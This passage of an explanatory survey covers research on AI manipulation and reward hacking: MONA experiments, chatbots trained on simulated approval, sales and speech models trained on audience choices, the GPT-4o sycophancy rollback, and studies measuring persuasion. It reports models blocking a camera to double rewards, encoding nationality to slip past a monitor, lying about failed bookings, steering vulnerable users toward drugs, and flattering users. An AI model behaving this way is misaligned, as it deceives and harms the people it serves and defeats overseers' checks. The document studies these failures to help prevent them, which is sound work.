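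Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment. A learner that invests in one copy then leaves the benefits to whichever learner comes next. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation could still reach 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping did not work well on the toy news site.

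### Choosing between versions of a product

A company can create an outer loop without thinking of it as training. Suppose it develops ten versions of a chatbot, each trained on ratings of single answers. It gives each version to a separate group of users for three months and keeps the one whose users return most often. The company is then selecting on three months of behaviour, even though no version was trained to look beyond one answer. A version that happens to make people a little more dependent on it is more likely to be kept.

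The winner may also just be the most useful version. Choosing once among ten candidates applies far less selection pressure than repeated copying across a large population. The results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that the risk grows with the number of candidates and the frequency of selection. It would also grow if each round started from the previous winner, because small changes could then accumulate.

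Context swapping would mean moving users between versions at random, so that no version kept the people it had changed. But the company could then no longer tell which version had retained its users, which was the purpose of the comparison. It could instead check directly for the unwanted change and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. This depends on somebody noticing the change, and flattery is easier to notice than a slow loss of users' confidence in their own judgement.

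The reward can also depend on predictions of what the user will do later. If a company scores each answer by predicting whether the user will still subscribe in a month, the score includes the later benefits of influencing that user. Optimising one answer at a time then offers little protection against manipulation.

### One step at a time with a far-sighted overseer

A purely myopic system is safer in some ways but less useful, because it has no reason to take a step that only helps later. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the system myopic but rewarding it immediately for steps that an overseer judges will help later.

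Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in state sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + …]

where E stands for the expected value and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

In training, the agent takes an action and receives an immediate reward, rᴵ. An overseer (a person, another model or a hand-written rule) also gives the action an approval score, rᴬ, based on how much it seems likely to help with the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this score on what the action actually led to. Training adjusts the agent using the sum rᴵ + rᴬ, and rewards from later steps do not count towards earlier actions.

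The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, as long as each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. It gains nothing by setting up a later step in a way the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval score.

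MONA was tested in three settings. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

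In another setting, the same kind of model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues set up the task so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality hardly ever penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed about the same.

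The remaining setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data the original team released for a neural-network agent. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it blocked the camera in 0.0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

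Both methods used the same reward signals, so the difference in results comes from the horizon and not from better supervision. The tests are small, though. The two language-model settings have only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three tests so that a multi-step trick would earn more reward.

### Where the approval comes from

The near-perfect figures on the grid also depended on an ideal overseer, whose approval the researchers computed from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned from examples to recognise intended and unintended behaviour. In the best version, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible because this run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original runs. An agent that mostly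 fails at the task has had little chance to discover that it can block the camera, so the fact that it never did is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

Farquhar and colleagues found that approval can be quite inaccurate and still work, as long as it doesn't depend on real outcomes. In a variant of the loan test, approval for each summary depended on whether a fixed copy of the decision model, given that summary, made the correct decision. Nationality began to influence the results again, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the fixed model towards the profitable answer.

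This is the MONA experiment closest to manipulating a person, because one system learned to sway another's judgement through wording alone. It also suggests that a company would lose much of MONA's protection if it calculated approval from retention figures. Even very accurate forecasts can cause problems. If traders in a prediction market notice a trick that will earn high reward, their bids will raise the forecast for it, and the overseer will approve something that nobody has explained.

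### What the method costs

An agent trained this way can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that expert players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have found it. In theory, MONA need not reduce performance, because an agent whose overseer scored every action by its true long-term value would learn the best possible policy. If the overseer scores actions by how well an expert would carry on from each point, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Real overseers will fall short of the ideal, so the agent will usually get less reward than it would have with ordinary training.

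Developers can compromise by letting training count a few steps of real reward before the overseer's judgement takes over. On the grid, the agent left the task undone when very short horizons were combined with poor approval, and it blocked the camera again when horizons were long. A range of horizons in between gave the intended behaviour, even with fairly noisy approval. The effect of horizon length can be less predictable in other settings. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91, because a promising second step leads into a trap. They don't recommend MONA for present-day systems, where they prefer better monitoring. They offer it mainly for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

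### When the overseer is the user

None of these tests includes a person whose opinions can change. In a consumer chatbot the overseer is often the user, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. MONA can't prevent a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, because doing so earns approval within a single step. Carroll and colleagues say the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles myopic training, so many chatbots may already have some of MONA's protection and some of its gaps.

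Bob's case shows one of these gaps. If natural Bob gives the approval, the system learns not to show him conspiracy content. But if a friend has already talked him into the theories, he will approve of that content and the system will keep showing it to him. MONA removes the incentive to change Bob for the sake of his later ratings, but it doesn't restore his judgement if it has already changed.

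Lasting influence can also build up as a by-product. An answer that flatters a user gets a good rating immediately, and a hundred such answers may leave her unable to tolerate criticism. Because each answer is rewarded at once, shortening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive to flatter. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to do unacceptable damage on its own, which helps against sudden harm but not against harm that accumulates.

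An outside overseer would avoid some of this. A clinician could score a companion chatbot's messages by their likely effect on the user, without seeing the user's ratings or whether she came back. Training would then reward the chatbot for impressing the clinician rather than for winning the user's approval. The clinician would also have to judge what is good for someone they may know only from a transcript.

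## What happens when language models are trained on approval, sales or votes

Many chatbots let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies like this feedback because it is free, unlike paid ratings, and because training on it may make a chatbot more pleasant to use. But such training also relies on users to judge the chatbot's answers, including users whose judgement is poor or easily swayed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users to see what a model learns from such feedback, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

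### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In most settings, a copy of the same model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that none was repeated in training.

The researchers trained the chatbot with repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual examples labelled good or bad and doesn't need two answers to the same question. In each round, the chatbot held a new batch of conversations. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth good and the worst-rated sixteenth bad, then trained the chatbot to write more like the good ones and less like the bad ones. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

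They built four settings, with conversations of one or two exchanges.

| Setting | Situation | What the simulated user rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by gambling, drugs, theft or similar | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure | Replies that don't mention an error | To claim success, ignore the failure or discourage the booking |
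| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The conversation after a good experience of trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals their ideology | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it began giving harmful replies, which became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked for reassurance about selling medication from her pharmacy to buy tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her on managing the inventory so that nobody would notice. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful replies in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

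Some of this follows from the set-up. In the overspending conversations, the rating model's instructions said that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, so any method that raises such a user's ratings will produce a chatbot that affirms overspending. In the booking setting, the chatbot's instructions said that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it.

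How easily KTO overrode the earlier safety training is more informative. KTO can only reinforce replies that the chatbot happens to write, and at first nearly all of those were acceptable. Training must therefore have amplified small differences in how indulgent the replies were, round after round.

### Finding the vulnerable few

Real people with an addiction often want a therapist to tell them hard truths, and might well give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that encouraged their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated validation highly, while the others preferred replies that discouraged the harmful behaviour. The researchers also gave the chatbot notes about each user, like those a memory feature might store. These described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

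Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating nearly everyone else properly. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade at smaller percentages. A chatbot gets the highest possible average rating by giving each group what it rewards, so ratings from the 98% who reward good advice don't protect the other 2%.

The researchers illustrate this with Pedro, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days and asks whether a small hit would get him through the week. They gave the same trained chatbot two versions of his notes that differed only in his character traits. It told the dependent Pedro that he needed the drug and told the other Pedro to try exercise or meditation. (This chatbot came from a run in which 10% of users were gameable.)

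A note that someone is gullible is an unusually strong hint, so the researchers also tried weaker ones. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red faster than it had learned from the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first made a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, the two groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, even though the others had given it no reason to.

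Half of the users in these follow-up tests were gameable. The tests show that a chatbot can learn from an arbitrary clue, but not that it would find a rare group through a faint one. When the clues in the opening message were faint, the chatbot had difficulty telling the groups apart in one exchange, but not in two.

Paid raters are harder to target this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share, such as not having time to check a fact. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll (2024) concludes that any information a model has about a user lets it exploit that user's particular vulnerabilities.

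### Flattery, deception and manipulation

Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy". The politics results show little more than sycophancy, since the chatbot agreed with opinions that users already held, and it had often done so before the training. Much of the therapy result is similar, because the chatbot gave users the permission they wanted. But the trained chatbot also gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether the notes suggested that the person was easily led.

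In the booking setting, chatbots deceived users rather than flattering them. A chatbot that claims to have reserved a table when the tool has failed creates a false belief, whatever its tone. A chatbot that responds to a failed ticket booking by asking whether New York is really worth visiting in this weather goes further, because it hides the failure and also tries to weaken the user's wish for a ticket. This second behaviour is manipulation under most of the definitions discussed earlier, including those that require a concealed aim.

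In the advice setting, the simulated users hadn't made up their minds, so they had no settled preference for the chatbot to endorse. The trained chatbot left out the drawbacks, and many more of the users took the risk.

The advice setting also comes closest to a case where a system changes a user first and is rewarded for it later. If the first reply led the user to try smoking, the user rated the next reply more highly. But the researchers built in that link by making the harmful action pleasant for users every time, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. In the other settings, the instructions fixed what users liked, and the chatbot's replies could not change it. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in a person's preferences or values.

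Some experiments used conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not much more common than with one or two steps. So the experiments support the claim that training produces manipulative replies when these earn approval almost at once. They barely test the argument that a lasting change in the user brings enough later reward to make up for the reward given up to produce it.

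The evidence about intent is weak too. The researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes included a claim that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot advised him not to take it in only one of 20 replies. In Pedro's case, the chatbot wrote that validating his beliefs would "keep him coming back to therapy". But the training had rewarded single replies and never return visits, so the chatbot can't have learned to pursue retention. It had been prompted to keep asking itself for a deeper motive, and may simply have written a plausible one. Williams and colleagues warn that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

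### Safety data and a second model's veto

To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues tried mixing in, in each round of training, examples from two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. This made little difference, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

The other remedy was a veto, in which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before they could be used as good examples. The researchers tried giving it a simple instruction to spot harmful replies, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and trying to combine their advantages didn't reliably help.

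One of the veto's two failures occurred in the therapy and politics settings. There it removed most of the harmful conversations, as intended, so the chatbot trained only on borderline ones. It still learned to write plainly harmful replies. A likely explanation is that the more indulgent borderline replies still got better ratings, and the chatbot extended that trend beyond anything in its training data. If so, removing every harmful example isn't enough, because training on the harmless ones can still make the chatbot harmful.

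In the booking and advice settings, the veto model missed many of the subtler problems, although the researchers had told it that booking users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding these would count as deception. With the veto in place, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead. In Carroll's example, a user wants tickets for an international film festival, and the chatbot replies that subtitles can be tiring over several films and suggests starting with something shorter. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because each fix leaves the incentive in place and the behaviour returns in a form harder to detect.

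The new behaviour may be worse for the user in one respect, because someone whom the chatbot has talked out of going to a festival may never learn that the tool failed, and so has no reason to try again. Someone with a false booking will find out by the time they reach the door.

These results concern one small veto model and a few sets of instructions. A stronger judge might catch the remark about subtitles, but it would have to recognise bad advice from its context, since a friend could make the same remark in good faith.

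### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues then used public tests to look for the faults their trained chatbots seemed to have. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. Another checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. A toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences and counts the offensive results.

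Scores on these tests often hardly changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harmful therapy behaviour largely intact, so a company that relied on these tests could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The tests missed the behaviour because signs that a user was vulnerable set it off, and the test questions contained no such signs. But chatbots also showed the behaviour in kinds of conversation they hadn't been trained on, and one trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings.

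A company could look for the problem by having another model read conversations similar to those used in training. This caught overt encouragement of harm but often missed subtle nudging. Outside auditors would also have difficulty, because they don't have those conversations and would have no particular reason to check how a chatbot treats people who like red.

### Pitches, speeches and posts

A company could also train a model on what it earns the company. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three such cases, in which a model writes a sales pitch from an Amazon listing, a political speech from a real candidate's campaign biography, or a social media post from a news article. They always instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

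El and Zou tested two training methods on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then role-played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom wrote down some thoughts and chose a version. The simpler method trained the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. The other method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

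They measured success by how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. To measure bad behaviour, they had GPT-4o check each message against its source. The table gives their results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Wins against the original model | Problem checked for | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
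| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% |

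In the same runs, populist phrasing in speeches rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became slightly more common, though they stayed below 2%. The problem got worse with training in nine of ten combinations of model, task and problem.

In their abstract, El and Zou give larger-sounding numbers, such as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is the excess over a 50% win rate, and the 14.0% is a relative rise from a low starting point. The two figures also come from different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, while the 14.0% rise came from the text-feedback run, which gained 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism. Only the social media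 figures, a 7.5-point gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single run.

GPT-4o checked for any figure that was not in the source, and "disinformation" is also a strong word for that. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. The error may be careless rounding rather than an attempt to mislead. A sales example is more clearly deceptive, because the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description did not mention that material.

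El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgements against human ones on 100 messages, 20 for each problem. The two mostly agreed, though GPT-4o missed four of the ten posts that people considered unsafe encouragement. El and Zou also repeated the whole experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Sales, votes and engagement rose again. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%, but disinformation in speeches did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence that training on audience choices increases bad behaviour is therefore fairly solid for exaggerated selling and populist language, but much weaker for the other problems.

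Misrepresentation also can't explain most of the success in sales. Llama's win rate rose by almost six points, while the share of misleading pitches rose by about a third of a point. Most of the winning pitches must have been better written, or closer to the audience's taste, without being false. The extra falsehoods look like a by-product that training failed to discourage. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so part of the increase may come from further training of any kind.

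### How much simulated users can tell us

All of these models learned from the feedback of other language models, which may be easier to fool than people. A simulated shopper can't check whether a watch case is silicone. A simulated patient never regrets the chatbot's advice the next day, and it rates every reply by the same fixed instruction. Real users' ratings are rarer and much less consistent, so those from a small vulnerable group might be too weak a signal for training to pick up. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might use what they already know to penalise invented claims.

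They tested part of this objection by showing people 49 pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate among simulated shoppers. The choices came from only 38 people, but the statistical test treats them as independent, so the result is less certain than its very small p-value suggests. It is still good evidence that a model can learn from simulated shoppers how to appeal to real ones. It isn't evidence that people reward deception, because only one or two of the trained model's 49 descriptions would have contained a misrepresentation if they resembled its others.

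Williams and colleagues ran no tests with people, partly because exposing real users to such chatbots would be unethical. They answer the objection with the 2% result. If training can find and exploit a small minority, the simulated users need to resemble only a few real people. This is a good reply to the complaint that most users are more sensible, but it doesn't address the worry about faint and inconsistent signals, because the simulated minority's signals were perfectly reliable.

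They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators into accepting wrong answers to factual and programming questions. They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. That is a reason for suspicion, but it could be a coincidence, because there are so few cases and so few companies disclose how they train their models.

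### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on user feedback, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

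Tests before the release gave little warning. The new version did well on automatic evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and the company's release process had no test for it. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

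The trial with users was very unlikely to reveal the problem. The company judged the new version by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the model had been trained partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well in a test that measures approval. The company was also choosing between versions according to how users responded, which is a small-scale example of the outer loop described earlier.

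OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed the model's system prompt as a temporary fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or problems with the model's personality, even when user trials had good results.

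The incident shows that a large company can unknowingly release a model that pleases users in harmful ways, but not how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its two accounts report no experiment that removed only the new signal. They mostly describe flattery. They also describe the model urging people to act on impulse, which is closer to the simulated therapist's behaviour, but neither reports that it picked out vulnerable users or lied to them to win approval.

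VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to 29 April. The emphasis there is different. OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and plans to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. As with clickbait, that should help if flattery eventually lowers users' ratings, but not if it leaves them satisfied and dependent on the chatbot.

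OpenAI also planned more personalisation, so that users could choose how ChatGPT behaves. They could then turn off flattery, but they could also ask for encouragement to gamble, unless the company sets limits. Personalisation that relies on stored information about users also carries the risk found in the simulations, where a chatbot used such notes to decide whom to mislead. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a vulnerable group of 2% would be ten million people.

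## Measuring influence within a conversation

The experiments on training relied mostly on simulated users, so they are weak evidence about how far a chatbot changes people. Researchers can measure this effect, called efficacy, directly by recording people's views or choices before and after a conversation. They can also examine what the chatbot wrote to measure its propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative means.

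A system can score high on manipulative tactics and low on change in people, or the reverse. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely claims that an offer ends tonight, and the shopper ignores it. Another assistant might give a voter accurate figures on hospital waiting times and shift her support for a policy by twenty points without manipulating her. Developers who measured only change in people would object to the accurate figures and overlook the false deadline. If they measured only tactics, they would catch the deadline but miss a system that changed people by a means they hadn't thought to list.

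### One model, three subjects and three countries

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working sites, 3,749 of them in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each person dealt with one subject. In public policy, some considered whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, participants split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer risks.

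Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. About a third chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with a model that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The rest read cards that favoured one side, so the experiments compare biased conversations with biased cards rather than with the absence of influence.

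Afterwards, participants could act on their view by giving up part of a bonus payment to donate to a campaign group, invest in the strategy they had chosen or get a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end, so the choices seemed real when they made them.

The table gives the share of people who switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured, among those who began on the other side. It also gives the share who committed money. The percentages were calculated from the counts and odds ratios in the paper.

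| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Switched sides, finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Switched sides, health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Committed money, policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Committed money, finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Committed money, health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Conversation had its largest effect in finance. In policy it changed opinions, but the rise in donations was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In health, the model without instructions to manipulate did no better than the cards, and was worse at strengthening views people already held. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the health chatbot stilted, since participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The health cards were also unusually convincing, perhaps because they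 looked like reviews from a focus group. How effective a system appears therefore depends partly on what researchers compare it with.

The investment figures may partly reflect increased confidence, because people staked money on whatever strategy they had settled on. Some may have invested because the conversation made them surer of their choice, not because it won them over to the fund the model favoured. The paper's odds ratios can also make the effects look larger than the percentages do. In finance, the odds that a participant's existing view grew much stronger were 4.76 times as high with the manipulating model as with the cards, but the share of participants was about three times as high (49% against 17%).

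Indian participants were more likely than participants in the other countries to commit money when the topic was policy or health, although their existing views strengthened less. A change in belief is therefore a poor guide to what people will do, even though both are used to measure efficacy.

The main weakness of experiments like these is that they differ from ordinary use. Participants could not leave the browser window to check what the model told them, and they had no earlier experience of the products because the products were fictional. Real users can check claims and draw on experience, which may make them harder to influence. But they may also trust an assistant that has given them good advice for months, and a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't show the effect of that trust.

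### Tactics and outcomes

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative tactic, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and pressure to conform. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal.

Instructing the model to manipulate people more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics but made no clear difference to how many people changed their minds about a policy or donated. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on sources such as the news were associated with more.

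These correlations are weak evidence about cause. Akbulut and colleagues present them as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. A model may also appeal to fear because the participant is already resisting, in which case fear would look ineffective even if it helped a little. Still, the results are good evidence that developers can't assume that counting tactics measures how much people change, though a low success rate doesn't excuse using the tactics.

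### What participants don't notice

The policy and finance tasks had no wrong answer, so a participant who changed sides was not necessarily worse off. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine making a purchase or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist and one with hidden subscription costs.

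Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One group's assistant tried to help. A second group's assistant had a hidden goal of steering participants to a particular harmful option, and a third group's had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial problems, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant, 28.3% and 35.8%, one in its results section and the other in its abstract. The list of tactics added almost nothing to these rates, much as the instruction to manipulate added little in the policy conversations with Gemini.

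These figures come closer to measuring manipulation than a change of opinion does, because the assistants hid their aims and the options were bad for the user by design. But the choices were hypothetical, so nobody spent money or fell out with a friend, and people may take a chatbot's advice more readily when the problem isn't their own.

Between 76% and 87% of participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the emotional problems, fewer than one in ten mentioned any sign of a hidden motive. In the financial problems, 13% did so with the simpler manipulative assistant and 29% with the one with the list. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives directly, so others may have noticed one without mentioning it. Even so, a company that relied on a satisfaction survey would have had little warning. Self-reports are least useful for covert influence, because people can't report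 influence they haven't noticed.

### Persuasive power is not manipulation

The largest recorded effects come from experiments that were not designed to measure manipulation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human persuader or a model, and rated it again. As a baseline, other participants had a neutral, non-political chat.

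The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Most of this effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again months later.

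In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p and the model by about 21p, compared with a neutral chat. These donations went to a real charity, unlike those in the Gemini experiments.

A model can persuade people without manipulating them. The fundraising model had instructions to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and someone who gives 21p more because of true, relevant facts has a good reason to do so. The policy conversations also appear to have worked mainly through information. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's message length and speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

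But the information didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

The same persuasion score can therefore come from honest argument, falsehoods or a mixture. Researchers can partly separate these by checking the claims. It is harder to tell whether 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, even if all are true, inform people or overwhelm them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise both possibilities. A listener who gives in because she can't keep up isn't really exercising her judgement, but her rating moves as far as if she had weighed every point.

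### Averages and the people they hide

All three experiments report mainly averages or overall rates, which can hide a few badly affected people. Suppose a chatbot moves two users in a hundred by 50 points and has no effect on the others. The average change is one point, the same as if everybody had moved by one. An experiment with a margin of error of 1.5 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues had when comparing models with debaters, could fail to detect that change.

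Breaking results down by group helps only if the groups match the vulnerability. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 49 subgroups, based on traits such as demographics and political views, and found a clear advantage for the models in 45 of them. This is evidence that the effect is widespread. But this breakdown would not reveal a chatbot that harmed only people in the middle of a relapse, and training on approval can produce this kind of targeting.

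Such people may also be missing from the sample, because Sabour and colleagues excluded volunteers who reported mental or physical health conditions, as the ethics of the experiment required. The study's estimates may therefore be too low for the people most at risk.

It would help to report how many people in each group changed a great deal, as well as the average change. The comparison group is needed because some people will give a very different rating the second time whatever happens in between. If 3% of people move 50 points after a neutral chat and 5% do after talking to the chatbot, the concern is the difference of two percentage points. Measuring that difference precisely takes thousands of participants for each new version of a product.

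### Models as judges

Experiments with people are too slow to score every conversation in training, so developers usually use a language model as a judge, which can score thousands of conversations. They give it definitions and examples of each tactic, show it a conversation, and ask it to mark which tactics are present or rate how strong they are.

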